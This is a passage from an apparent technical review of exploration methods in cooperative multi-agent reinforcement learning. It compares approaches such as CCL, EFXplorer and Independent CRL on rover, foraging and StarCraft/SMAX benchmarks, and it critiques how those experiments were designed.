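The percentage gain for QMIX is so large partly because plain QMIX got no reward on several tasks, and a low baseline inflates percentages. But EMAX did turn some of those failures into successes. Only VDN and QMIX with EMAX learned a task in which four agents have to push a boulder together. On several foraging tasks with very sparse rewards, QMIX, MAVEN and EMC got no reward. In the warehouse simulator that Allman and colleagues used, QMIX failed with and without EMAX, while EMAX improved independent DQN by 330% and VDN by 252%. The gains were smaller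 on tasks with dense rewards.

Several parts of the method contribute to these gains, so the percentages do not measure the effect of exploration alone. On a foraging task with four agents, replacing the optimistic action choice with epsilon-greedy and replacing the averaged targets with ordinary ones each lowered the returns of all three algorithms. Larger single networks did not close the gap, so extra computation alone does not explain it. None of the 21 tasks comes from SMAC, and the comparison does not include Jian Hu and colleagues' version of QMIX.

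EMAX shares a limitation with EMC. Until the agents first succeed, the ensemble can lead them to unfamiliar situations but cannot identify which of those require a joint action. On a foraging task with three agents, the five Q-functions at first disagreed about equally on all actions. They disagreed more on joint pick-ups than on other actions only after the agents had sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed to lift food together.

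## Rewards for joint novelty: counterfactual conditional likelihood and its rivals

A novelty bonus that depended on the whole team's behavior could guide the team before its first success. But most novelty bonuses reward an agent for observations that are new to it, regardless of what its teammates have seen.

Agents with private novelty bonuses can all explore the same states, because five agents that follow one path each earn the full bonus for it. They can also scatter and seldom meet. *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* (2024) describes two agents that each stand somewhere familiar but have rarely stood there at the same time. Their joint situation is new, but private bonuses give neither agent anything for it. The paper's method, MACE, rewards each agent with the sum of all the agents' novelty. That sum is also small in this case, so MACE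 adds a term for an agent's influence on its teammates' novelty.

Another option is to measure the novelty of the agents' combined observations, as *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does. Every agent then gets the same bonus, even one that stood still while its teammates found something new. Counterfactual conditional likelihood (CCL) is meant to give each agent a separate bonus for its own part in the team's exploration. Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, designed it for tasks that give a reward only at the end of an episode, and only if enough agents have acted together.

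The agents train with MAPPO, a team version of PPO in which a central network estimates values during training. MAPPO has no ε. Each agent samples its actions from learned probabilities, independently of the others, so without a bonus, coordinated exploration depends on their random choices coinciding, as it does with ε-greedy.

### How the CCL reward works

The reward compares an agent's actual observation with a counterfactual one, meaning what it would have observed if it had not moved. Aydeniz and colleagues use the agent's previous observation for this. In symbols, agent i's reward at step t is

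r_i = log p(o_i | o_−i) − log p(õ_i | o_−i)

where o_i is the agent's observation, õ_i is its previous one, and o_−i stands for the current observations of all its teammates. Both terms use the same teammates' observations, so the difference reflects only what agent i did.

Nobody knows these probabilities, so the algorithm estimates them by counting similar cases:

1. A fixed network with random weights turns each agent's observation into four numbers. Joined together, these describe the team, with 20 numbers for five agents.
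2. The algorithm stores these descriptions in a memory. It measures how far the current description is from its k-th nearest neighbour in the memory, and does the same for the counterfactual description. The larger of the two distances becomes the radius for both.
3. It then looks only at agent i's own four numbers and counts the stored cases that lie within the radius, n for the actual observation and ñ for the counterfactual one.
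4. The estimate of the reward is ψ(n + 1) − ψ(ñ + 1), where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm of the count.

Suppose an agent moves from a place with 12 stored cases within the radius to one with 2. The estimate is 0.92 − 2.53 = −1.60. The formula therefore penalises the move, which is correct if a likely observation should earn more than an unlikely one.

The published algorithm, however, flips the sign, passes the result through ln(1 + eˣ) to keep the bonus positive, and then caps it at 5. The agent in the example earns 1.79 for moving to the rarer place and would earn 0.18 for moving back. An agent whose observation doesn't change earns 0.69 at every step.

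The flipped sign has a reasonable interpretation. The shared radius comes from a standard mutual information estimator, in which a low count in one variable's own space, within a radius set by the joint distance, suggests that the variables are closely related. CCL would then reward an agent for moving somewhere more closely tied to where its teammates are, which fits the stated aim of favouring regions where the agents' observations are strongly correlated. But a low count can also mean that the agent has rarely been there, and the experiments do not separate the two explanations.

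Teammates affect the bonus only through the radius. The distance between two team descriptions is the largest difference between their corresponding numbers, so one agent in an unusual place makes the radius large. Both counts then rise and become more alike, and the bonus moves towards the 0.69 that an agent receives for standing still. Aydeniz and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates become less accurate as the team grows, and this may be one reason.

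### Rovers that have to arrive together

The main tests use a simulated planetary survey. Rovers move over a plane for 50 steps and have to observe points of interest. A point earns a reward only if a minimum number of rovers, called the coupling factor, observe it at the same time. The team receives its reward at the end of the episode.

The comparison method gives each rover a private entropy bonus, log(d + 1), where d is the distance from its current observation to its k-th nearest earlier observation in the same episode. A third method, the mixture, adds this bonus to the CCL reward with a weight α. Aydeniz and colleagues averaged ten runs of each.

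| Points of interest | Rovers in the team | Rovers needed at a point | Private entropy | CCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 8, 10 | 3, 4, 5 | moderate reward | higher reward in all three settings |
| 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | fails to observe the point | high reward |

With a single point, the whole team has to be there to earn the reward, which is either 0 or 1. In the five-rover version, movement maps show the private-entropy teams clustering in the same regions. The CCL teams spread out towards the point, and the mixture teams spread slightly further. The maps run to training iteration 400, which is 480,000 steps at 1,200 steps per iteration. If five rovers each spent 10% of that time near the point, they would all be there by chance on about five steps.

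The mixture learned faster than CCL alone with two points, but helped less with one. Of the five values of α tested, 0.5 worked best in settings where private entropy alone had some success, and 0.1 worked best where private entropy alone failed. A private bonus is therefore useful when it already leads some agents to the right place, and otherwise it mostly dilutes the CCL reward.

Aydeniz and colleagues also tried three games in which three agents face a learning adversary: catching it, reaching a landmark it defends, and keeping it away from a landmark. CCL beat private entropy in all three games, and the mixture did better still.

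These results support CCL over one private bonus, but the experiments omit the most relevant rivals, which are a joint-novelty bonus, a shared goal as in CMAE, and a value-based method with epsilon-greedy exploration. In the rover tasks, the algorithm also multiplies the CCL bonus by a point's value when a rover comes within range of that point. This can direct the rovers towards valuable points, so the bonus there does not reward exploration alone. The algorithm does not scale the bonus this way in the three adversary games.

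### Bonuses for a teammate's novelty and for its intentions

*MIR* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) rewards an agent when its teammate sees something new. For example, an agent that opens a door earns the bonus if its teammate can now see a new room, even though its own view may barely change. The method adds this mutual bonus to an existing private bonus. In the test mazes, which have doors, keys and switches, the team earns up to 2 points, and only once every agent has reached the target. On a 16-by-16 map for two agents, the private bonus NovelD scored 0.44 on its own and 1.25 with the mutual bonus, while MAPPO without any bonus scored 0.04. On an 8-by-8 map for three agents, adding the mutual bonus lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.60. On the 16-by-16 version of that map, every method scored 0.03 or less.

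*Wonder Wins Ways* (Pan, Liu and Wang, 2025) proposes CERMIC, which rewards transitions that carry a lot of information for a model the agent trains alongside its policy. The model includes an estimate of nearby agents' intentions, which should help to separate purposeful behaviour from noise. Pan and colleagues trained on sparse rewards but measured most final scores with the original dense rewards. CERMIC had the best or joint-best score in 12 of 15 scenarios. In a randomised StarCraft battle between Protoss teams of five, it raised MAPPO's win rate from 61% to 70% and QMIX's from 60% to 73%.

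Pan and colleagues also report that MAPPO with epsilon-greedy exploration won 61% of the Protoss battles, the same as plain MAPPO. In a task where agents balance a package on a beam, it scored 63.3, ahead of plain MAPPO (60.3) and the novelty-sharing method MACE (60.0), but behind CERMIC with MAPPO (67.3).

### Bonuses that wear off at a meeting point

A bonus that leads agents to the right place may not keep them coming back. *When Intrinsic Motivation Fails* (2025), a workshop paper with preliminary experiments, describes tasks in which a team has to pass several checkpoints in order, with the agents in particular places together at each one, and is rewarded only after the last. While the agents search for the second checkpoint, they keep passing the first, and a bonus based on lifetime visits shrinks every time. The paper calls the resulting failure coordination de-synchronisation.

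A typical bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits so far, so a square visited 100 times gives 0.1 and one visited 10,000 times gives 0.01. Suppose two agents must stand on separate switches to open a door, and one has visited its switch 100 times and the other 10,000 times. The first agent still has a reason to return but the second has almost none, so the door stays shut even though both had learned how to open it.

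The paper tests this on small grid maps with two agents, doors and switches, varying the number of checkpoints and how often the layout makes agents retrace their steps. It compares three bonuses: a lifelong bonus based on visit counts since training began, an episodic bonus given only for the first visit in each episode, and the product of the two.

All three did about equally well on a maze with one checkpoint. The lifelong bonus did slightly worse than the product on a map with two checkpoints and little backtracking. It did much worse on two maps with more backtracking, while the product kept its performance. In the hardest of these, one agent has to cross the starting area again to reach the second door.

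The results show that a lifelong bonus fails on such maps, but they do not establish the explanation. In the experiments the agents shared their novelty, and in one of the two versions every agent received the same sum, so the bonus could not wear off at different times for different agents. The product also wears off, because it is the lifelong bonus multiplied by 0 or 1.

Its success may have a different cause. With a lifelong bonus alone, an agent can stay in a fairly new square and collect the bonus at every step. Under the product, the agent can collect a bonus from that square only once per episode, so it has to keep moving to collect more, and passing the first checkpoint lets it reach more squares where a bonus is still available. Recording the bonus at each checkpoint during training would help distinguish the two explanations.

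### Bonuses that outweigh the task

A bonus can also damage cooperation if its weight β in the agents' reward is too large, because an agent may then get more reward by exploring than by helping its team. *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Yoon and Kim, 2026) measured this with 27 Marines against 30 in SMAX, a faster simulator modelled on SMAC. A fixed β of 0.3 pushed the average return below 0.2, while a β of 0.1 did about as well as the paper's own method. Every other exploration method in the comparison, including MAVEN, ended below 0.26.

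The method lowers β as the team's return rises and gives each agent a share that depends on how steady its bonus is. If an agent's bonus has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its quality is μ²/(μ² + σ²). An agent with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a quality of 0.8, and the method doubles its β on the 27-Marine map. If the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.6, the quality is 0.2 and β falls to a tenth. This lets the team use a β that would otherwise make it collapse.

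Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, remove the weight altogether. Their method, EFXplorer, maximises the agents' total novelty on the condition that the team does at least as well at the task as it did under its previous policy:

maximise Σ J_int,i(π) subject to J_ext(π) ≥ J_ext(π̂)

J_int,i is agent i's expected total bonus, J_ext is the expected return from the task, π is the new joint policy and π̂ the previous one. To make this usable at each step, EFXplorer gives every agent an exploration budget zᵢ, the amount of novelty it should collect in an episode. It then looks at two numbers:

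- the task advantage, which is how much better the chosen joint action is than the previous policy's average from the same state;
- the novelty surplus, which is the novelty the agent expects to collect minus what remains of its budget.

In EFXplorer, the agent learns from whichever is smaller. Suppose a joint action has a task advantage of −0.3, while its novelty surplus and its advantage in novelty are both +0.5. A weighted sum with β = 1 gives +0.2 and would make the agents take the action more often, whereas EFXplorer uses −0.3 and makes them take it less often. The task advantage includes estimated future rewards, so the agents can still learn to accept a short-term loss that later rewards outweigh.

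Conversely, if an action helps the task but the agent is behind on its budget, the agent learns from the novelty signal, which may discourage the action, so the size of the budget matters. After each round of 64 to 200 parallel simulations, the algorithm finds the most novel run among those whose task return beat a running reference, and moves the budgets towards the novelty collected in that run. If no run beat the reference, the budgets don't change. When Son and colleagues fixed the budget at its starting value, exploration stopped, and when they fixed it at a high value, coordination broke down.

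Each agent's bonus is private. A network for each agent learns how long it usually takes to get from one state to another, and the bonus is the shortest of these times from any state the agent has already visited in the episode to its current state. An agent earns more by travelling far than by circling near its starting point, so the bonus encourages persistence. Son and colleagues also tried a bonus based on the whole team's state, but it did worse, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning distances in such a large space. EFXplorer therefore uses private novelty, the opposite choice from CCL's, and limits the harm it can do.

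### What EFXplorer achieved

The clearest gain was in a SMAX battle of 5 Marines against 6. The table compares EFXplorer after 20 million steps with MAPPO plus the same kind of bonus at two fixed weights. A return of 1 is a reference level for good play. The third column gives the share of fighting steps on which at least as many Marines were attacking as there were enemies in range.

| Method | Return | Attacks without being outnumbered | Steps per battle |
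|---|---|---|---|
| EFXplorer | 0.80 | 80% | 65 |
| Fixed weight, β = 0.1 | 0.31 | 30% | 14.5 |
| Fixed weight, β = 1 | 0.30 | 22% | 13.9 |

EFXplorer won 60% of its battles. Its Marines stayed close together, drew a few enemies forward and fought them with local superiority. At β = 1, the Marines fought separately or split their fire and died early. The methods had about the same return after 5 million steps, so the difference emerged later, as EFXplorer's team refined its tactics.

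Son and colleagues tested whether the growing budget mattered on a task in which four agents have to push a heavy package to a goal. After 6 million steps, the full method had a return of 0.76, compared with 0.16 for a version with fixed budgets. By 9 million steps the gap had narrowed, with returns of 1.07 and 0.80.

EFXplorer's advantage was small elsewhere. On a pursuit game and a task in which agents turn a wheel, the fixed-weight method reached average returns of 0.99 and 1.00 over five values of β, and EFXplorer reached 1.00 on both. EFXplorer learned slightly faster and varied less between runs. On a task in which eight agents cross through a narrow passage, a β of 0.1 worked well but 0.02 and 1 did not. Much of EFXplorer's benefit is therefore that the weight doesn't need tuning, though training takes about 1.7 times as long as with plain MAPPO.

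Most of these tasks have dense rewards. The package task rewards every bit of progress towards the goal, although one agent can hardly move the package alone. Under its rules, EFXplorer would probably struggle if the task gave no reward until the team had finished it. Every run would then return zero, so none would beat a reference of zero, and the budgets would stay at the starting value that stopped exploration in the ablation. CCL's bonus doesn't depend on beating a reference return and is available from the first episode.

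## Win-or-lose StarCraft: reaching a goal without an exploration bonus

A team can also explore from the first episode without any bonus. Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, trained teams on StarCraft battles that give a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Their method, Independent CRL (contrastive reinforcement learning), gives the team a goal to reach, which in StarCraft is a total enemy health of zero, and doesn't learn from the reward.

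### Learning which actions come before which outcomes

The method extends a single-agent approach from *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). Contrastive learning trains a network to distinguish pairs that belong together from pairs that don't. Here, a genuine pair consists of one agent's observation and action at some step and the enemy's total health at a later step of the same battle. A false pair combines the same observation and action with the enemy's total health from another pair in the training batch.

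The critic, which scores the agents' actions, has two parts. One turns an observation o and an action a into a vector φ(o, a), and the other turns an outcome g into a vector ψ(g). The score is the negative distance between the two vectors:

f(o, a, g) = −‖φ(o, a) − ψ(g)‖

Training moves the vectors of genuine pairs together and those of false pairs apart. For each action, the critic has to pick the right outcome from all those in the batch, typically 256. If it learns to do this as well as possible, e^f is proportional to the probability that outcome g follows the action, with earlier outcomes counting for more. If f is −1 for shooting and −2 for retreating with the same outcome, that outcome is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to follow shooting as retreating.

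The algorithm picks an outcome a random number of steps ahead. At the setting Nimonkar and colleagues used, it picks the outcome 70 steps ahead half as often as the one at the next step. The critic can therefore connect an action directly to a much later result, whereas one-step Q-learning has to pass a reward back through every step in between.

The algorithm learns from lost battles by relabelling them with the outcomes the team reached, then training the critic and the policy on those outcomes. Suppose the enemy's total health starts at 1 and the team loses with 0.6 remaining. The team failed to reach 0, but the battle is still a successful example of how to reach 0.6. The policy takes a goal as an input, so it learns how to reach many different outcomes. During battles, every agent always gets the goal 0.

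All agents share one policy network and one critic, but each agent acts on its own observations. There is no mixing network, so QMIX's monotonicity constraint does not apply.

Nimonkar and colleagues gave the critic the probability of an agent choosing each action, instead of the single action the agent took. This makes it easier to train the policy using the critic's gradient. When they gave the critic the single action, the team never won a battle on the 2s3z map.

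### Exploring before the first win

Until the first win, the agents pursue an outcome that has never occurred, so the critic's scores for it are guesses, which may not help the agents reach it. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, found that such guesses did help single agents. On three robot-arm tasks, random actions produced no successes in 600,000 episodes. An agent that always pursued the final goal first succeeded after about 3,200 to 15,900 episodes, depending on the task. Before its first success, it learned to move the arm, then to push the object and then to pick it up. The researchers had expected the approach to explore badly and said they had no clear theory of why it worked.

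Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, showing that the policy behaves as if it were rewarded at each step for how closely the current state's vector matches the goal's vector. At the start of training, all the vectors are nearly the same, so every state matches the goal well. Training gradually removes the part that all vectors share, because it doesn't help the critic distinguish between states. States the agent has often visited without reaching the goal therefore become less similar to it, and the agent moves on to unvisited states, which have kept their similarity. After the first success, the states along the successful path become more similar to the goal, so the agent returns to that path.

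To test this, Bastankhah and colleagues gave a patch of states in a four-room maze the same vector as the goal. The agent often detoured through the patch on its way to the real goal. They also replaced the neural networks with a table that stored one vector per state, and the agent still explored well on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. When the table instead stored a separate number for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples. The exploration therefore depends on compact vectors, where changing one state's vector also changes its similarity to many other states.

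Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that the same mechanism works in teams. There may also be a simpler reason in StarCraft. The outcome is a single number, which random shots lower from the first battles on. A critic that has learned which actions lead to 0.8 instead of 0.9, and to 0.6 instead of 0.8, will probably favour similar actions when the goal is 0.

In snapshots from training on 2s3z, the units at first fled to the edge of the map and died there. Later they stood still and shot at the approaching enemies. By 4 million steps they were retreating between shots and concentrating their fire, and by 8 million steps Stalkers and Zealots had taken on different roles. Agents trained with an ordinary reward-based method kept acting more or less at random.

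Nimonkar and colleagues say that the team had tried several strategies by 2 million steps, before it had won a single battle. In another experiment in the same paper, on the same map, the average win rate was 8% after 1 million steps. Some runs therefore won early, and they could have made their later progress by learning from those wins. The evidence for exploration before the first success is stronger for the robot arm than for StarCraft.

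### Results with a reward only for winning

Nimonkar and colleagues ran the main tests on SMAX, with five runs per method. They compared Independent CRL with two reward-based methods, MAPPO and IPPO. IPPO trains each agent with PPO on its own observations and the shared reward, without MAPPO's central value network. The table shows the average of the highest win rates reached during training.

| Map | Independent CRL | MAPPO | IPPO |
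|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 94% | 36% | 0% |
| 8m | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| 2s3z | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 100% | 0% | 0% |

On four of the maps, only independent CRL won any battles. On 3m, its win rate was 2.6 times MAPPO's, which the paper rounds to three, and MAPPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. Two runs that won about 90% of their battles and three that won none would give almost exactly these figures. If that is what happened, MAPPO learned the map well whenever it got its first wins, but most runs never got any.

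Scoring methods by their highest win rate favours those whose performance later drops. Nimonkar and colleagues estimated the probability that Independent CRL beats MAPPO on a randomly chosen SMAX map as 94% using the highest win rates and 86% using the final ones.

The proposed method was not tuned for each map, while the baselines used settings that the simulator's developers had tuned for each task, though not for a reward given only at the end of a won battle.

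Nimonkar and colleagues also tried to help MAPPO explore on 2s3z by adding noise to its actions, a bonus for less predictable actions, or noise to the network's parameters. They tried several strengths of noise and bonus, but no version won a battle. Parameter noise is the most interesting failure because it is a crude kind of committed exploration. In its usual form it lasts for a whole episode, and in a team that shares one network it changes every agent's behaviour at once. But a random change to the network is unlikely to produce a winning plan.

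### MASER and LAGMA without kill rewards

On 2s3z, Nimonkar and colleagues added two methods designed for sparse rewards. MASER (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives each agent a promising observation from an earlier episode as a subgoal, and a bonus for getting closer to it. LAGMA (Na and Moon, 2024) records paths that led to high returns and gives the team a bonus for following one of them.

Independent CRL won 60% of its battles after 5 million steps, while MASER and LAGMA won almost none. In the experiment that gave the 8% figure, Independent CRL won 33% at 5 million steps and 82% at 8 million. The result varies considerably between sets of five runs, but both 33% and 60% are far above the baselines.

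MASER and LAGMA probably failed because they had no information to work with. MASER picks the observations with the highest Q-values, and before the first win those values reflect little more than the networks' random starting weights. LAGMA's bonus for moving to a state s′ is

γ ( C(s′) − max Q(s′, a′) )

where C is the average return the team has collected from states like s′, and the bonus is never negative. If the team has never won, C is 0 everywhere. The Q-values also drift towards 0, so there is almost no bonus.

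MASER and LAGMA were originally tested with a more generous reward. Jeon and colleagues called it sparse, but it gave the team 200 points for winning and 10 for each enemy killed, and subtracted 5 for each unit lost. On 2s3z, a team that kills four enemies and then loses all five of its own units still earns 15 points. MASER can use such partial successes to choose subgoals, and LAGMA can use them to rank paths.

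The comparison leaves out MAVEN, EMC, CMAE, and QMIX with either its default or its tuned settings. Nimonkar and colleagues use MASER as a substitute for older methods because it had beaten QMIX, MAVEN and others. But MASER beat MAVEN with the kill rewards, so that result can't show how MAVEN would do without them. Na and Moon also used kill rewards when they compared LAGMA with EMC. With a reward only for winning, CMAE had won 48% of its battles on 3m and none on 3s_vs_5z. Independent CRL does far better than the methods it was tested against, but these results can't be used to rank it against explicit committed exploration.

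### How much information the goal adds

The methods learn from different information, although Nimonkar and colleagues describe the comparison as fair because all the methods have access to the same sparse reward. A reward-based team gets one number per battle, which is always 0 until the first win. Independent CRL uses the enemy's total health throughout the battle, and relabelling turns every change in health into an example of what leads to a lower or higher total. SMAC's default reward, which teams receive for dealing damage, contains much the same information.

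To test whether their choice of outcome mattered, they replaced the total health with all the agents' observations. The goal was then an arbitrary earlier state with every enemy's health set to 0. This worked even better than the total health on 2s3z, so their method doesn't need someone to pick out the relevant variable. But the observations include the enemies' health, so the agents could still learn from partial progress.

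A second experiment gave other methods the same relabelled outcomes, which makes it the fairest test of the learning method itself. The table shows average win rates over five runs on 2s3z.

| Method | After 4 million steps | After 8 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CRL | 18% | 82% |
| Copying the actions that led to each outcome | 33% | 38% |
| The same method with a single-network critic | 5% | 31% |
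| A related classifier trained one step at a time | 1% | 16% |
| Ordinary value learning with relabelled goals | 0% | 0% |

Graded outcomes were therefore not enough for a high win rate. Ordinary value learning won no games, and replacing the critic's two vectors with a single network lowered the win rate from 82% to 31%. That drop supports Bastankhah and colleagues' view that the vectors matter. Simply copying actions was ahead after 3 and 4 million steps but then levelled off.

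Neither experiment included a team rewarded for damage as well as winning. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison. On six SMAX tasks, with ten runs each, Independent CRL scored 0.84 overall, where 1 is best. The paper's own version, which trains the policy with PPO, scored 0.96, about level with IPPO trained on SMAX's default reward, half of which comes from damage and half from winning.

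IPPO won no games on 3m, 8m and 6h_vs_8z in Nimonkar and colleagues' tests. Osman and colleagues included all three maps in their six tasks, where IPPO with a reward for damage did as well overall as the best goal-reaching method. Much of Independent CRL's lead therefore comes from learning from partial progress when the baselines cannot.

Goals may still be easier to specify than rewards. On a randomised battle with ten units a side, Osman and colleagues trained IPPO with each of three rewards, based on damage, kills or only the final result. They trained their own method with each of three goals, based on total enemy health, each enemy's health or the share of visible enemies still alive. IPPO's win rate varied far more with the reward than their method's did with the goal.

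### Random starts in SMACv2

Nimonkar and colleagues also tested five-unit and ten-unit versions of SMACv2, which randomises units and positions, again with a reward only for winning. Independent CRL learned faster than MAPPO on both. MAPPO ended with the better policy on average with five units, but Independent CRL had the higher win rate with ten.

The reward-based methods did better on SMACv2 than on the standard maps, although SMACv2 is generally considered harder. Nimonkar and colleagues suggest that the environment's randomness makes the agents explore more widely. This seems plausible, since a new starting position puts the whole team in an unfamiliar situation without any agent having to take an unusual action.

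Another possibility is that some random starts are easy to win. If one start in 100 is so favourable that untrained agents win half the time, the team will get its first reward after about 200 battles on average. It can then apply what it learns from those wins to harder starts. Nimonkar and colleagues did not distinguish between the two explanations, but they could have done so by checking whether the early wins came mostly from favourable starts.

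### Whether commitment has to be explicit

Independent CRL has no mechanism that commits the team to an exploratory plan. The agents don't share a random draw, and the algorithm doesn't choose unfamiliar states for them to visit. Its results on SMAX therefore contradict the claim that a team needs such a mechanism to learn long joint plans from a reward given only at the end.

The agents' behaviour is still much like committed exploration. They all pursue the same goal throughout the battle, and they share a policy that changes only gradually, so the team fights many battles in one style before changing to another. The failure of MAPPO with added noise shows that independent random choices alone did not achieve this.

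A shared goal can also remove one obstacle to coordination. In the 10.4 payoff game, an agent that judges actions by their average payoff avoids A because A yields zero when its teammate picks B. If the goal is instead a payoff of exactly 10.4, only A can lead to it, so the critic will favour A as long as the teammate has sometimes picked A too. The zero payoffs don't count against A because the critic estimates the chance of reaching the goal, not the average reward. Similarly, the penalty for arriving alone in the grid game would not discourage an agent whose goal is for both to arrive together. The drawback is that the team ignores safer alternatives, even if it seldom reaches the goal.

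This advantage depends on the team having reached the goal at least once, or on other outcomes that lead towards it. Neither condition is met in the ten-step game. If the outcome is the total return and the goal is 13, both branches produce the same returns until the last step. Relabelling would teach the agents to reach 10 on either branch, but those examples would not favour the A branch or the joint switch at its end. Nimonkar and colleagues did not test such a task. In all their StarCraft maps, the team can reduce the enemy's health gradually.

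## How the methods scale with team size and task length

Independent random actions become exponentially less likely to complete a joint plan as the plan involves more agents or steps. Committed exploration is meant to avoid this, so it should help most in large teams and long tasks. The table gives the largest team and the longest wait for a reward in tests of each method. In most rows, these two figures come from different experiments.

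| Method | Largest team | Longest wait for a reward | Kind of reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned QMIX | 27 | until a shot hits | damage, kills, victory | won 100% with 27 Marines against 30 |
| Weighted QMIX | 24 | until two predators catch a prey | damage, kills, victory; captures | solved the 24-agent battle and predator-prey |
| SVDE | 8 | until a shot hits | damage, kills, victory | won 93% with 8 Marines against 8 |
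| MAVEN | 27 | until agents collect food on a 15×15 grid | dense and sparse | lowest score with 27 Marines; 0.04 or less on the large foraging grid |
| EMC | 27 | until two agents arrive together on an 11×12 grid | dense and sparse | level with other methods with 27 Marines; solved the grid game |
| CMAE | 3 | a whole battle | victory only | won 48% with 3 Marines, 0% with 3 Stalkers |
| EITI, EDTI | 4 | until two agents have crossed a room | completion only | needed at least 160 million steps with two agents |
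| CCL | 10 | an 80-step episode | end of episode | beat a private bonus at every team size |
| EFXplorer | 10 | usually one step | mostly dense | clear gain with 5 Marines, small gains elsewhere |
| Independent CRL | 10 | a whole battle | victory only, but it learns from enemy health | won 84–100% with 3 to 8 units |

Every result in the table with more than ten agents comes from a StarCraft battle that rewards each point of damage. The tasks that gave a reward only at the end had at most ten agents. The table therefore has no results for large teams that wait a long time for a reward, where committed exploration should matter most.

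### Large StarCraft teams

MAVEN's clear gains on SMAC were on corridor and 6h_vs_8z, which have six agents each. EMC's clearest gains were on corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, with six and eight agents. With 27 Marines, EMC only matched its baselines and MAVEN came last, so both methods seem to stop helping in larger teams.

The rest of the evidence is less clear. Zheng and colleagues also found EMC best on three maps with 12, 14 and 15 agents, although the other methods could win games there too. But the curiosity weight on those maps was only 0.0001, so the gain probably came from the episodic memory. MAVEN scored lowest on five maps, with teams of 2, 5, 10, 10 and 27 agents, so its low score with 27 Marines is weak evidence that it performs poorly with large teams.

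Rashid and colleagues ran Weighted QMIX with a shorter and a longer epsilon schedule on bane_vs_bane, where 20 Zerglings and 4 Banelings face an identical army. Both versions of Weighted QMIX solved the map with either schedule, but QMIX did not. Rashid and colleagues attribute QMIX's failure to how it represents values rather than a lack of exploration. More exploration adds more poor joint actions to the data, and QMIX tries to fit all of them.

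This problem should grow with team size. At ε = 0.05, at least one agent acts randomly on 14% of steps in a team of three and on 71% of steps in a team of 24. If ε falls linearly from 1 to 0.05 over a million steps, an average of 12.6 of the 24 agents act randomly on each of those steps. In larger teams, epsilon-greedy exploration is therefore less likely to find a particular joint action and collects less data about what happens when everyone acts well. The bane_vs_bane result supports this explanation, but Rashid and colleagues did not run the same battle with fewer units.

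The amount of exploration a team needs also depends heavily on the map. Rashid and colleagues found that 6h_vs_8z required a longer annealing schedule, and even then only Weighted QMIX learned a good policy. The longer schedule did not help any method on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. On corridor, QMIX won battles only with the longer schedule. In *AIR*, Zhou, Zhang and Fan tested QMIX with epsilon annealed over 100,000 and over 500,000 steps. The longer schedule helped on 6h_vs_8z but made QMIX fail completely on corridor. Both maps have six agents, so team size can't explain the difference. The two groups' results on corridor conflict, perhaps because their versions of QMIX differed in other settings.

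### Changing the number of agents

The cleanest test would add agents and keep everything else the same. *SVDE* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) comes close with two battles between equal numbers of Marines. Its method gives each agent a private curiosity bonus and replays useful episodes more often. "Scalable" in the method's full name refers to running many copies of the game in parallel, not to larger teams. Running the copies in parallel raised training updates from about 12,000 to 40,000 per hour. The six maps tested have only two to eight agents.

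The table shows the median win rates.

| Method | 3 Marines against 3 | 8 Marines against 8 |
|---|---|---|
| SVDE | 93% | 93% |
| QMIX | 90% | 85% |
| QTRAN | 90% | 85% |
| VDN | 95% | 85% |
| Weighted QMIX | 91% | 80% |
| MAVEN | 90% | 75% |

An agent has 9 actions in the smaller battle and 14 in the larger one, so the number of joint actions rises from 729 to about 1.5 billion. The win rates fell by at most 15 percentage points. The number of joint actions is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when the agents receive frequent rewards and the algorithm learns a separate Q-value for each agent.

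MAVEN's win rate fell the most, which fits the idea that a shared latent variable is less useful in a larger team. However, each test consisted of 32 battles, so a 5-point difference is fewer than two battles and a 15-point difference is about five. Qi and colleagues also trained for 500,000 steps on the smaller map and about a million on the larger one, and the longer training could hide some of the drop in win rate from adding agents. SVDE's steady win rate is good evidence that it scales, but only up to eight agents.

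In Zhao and colleagues' foraging results, adding a fourth agent on a 15-by-15 grid with five food items raised QMIX's return from 0.08 to 0.15 and MAVEN's from 0.03 to 0.04. The fourth agent made the task easier, at least for QMIX, probably because more agents were searching for the same food.

Aydeniz and colleagues tested CCL with three to ten rovers and say that it scales well with the number of agents. But in larger teams, more rovers had to observe a point together. To see why this matters, we can suppose that each rover is near a point 10% of the time, independently of the others.

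| Rovers in the team | Rovers needed | Share of steps with enough rovers there |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 3 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 3 | 7% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.16% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.001% |

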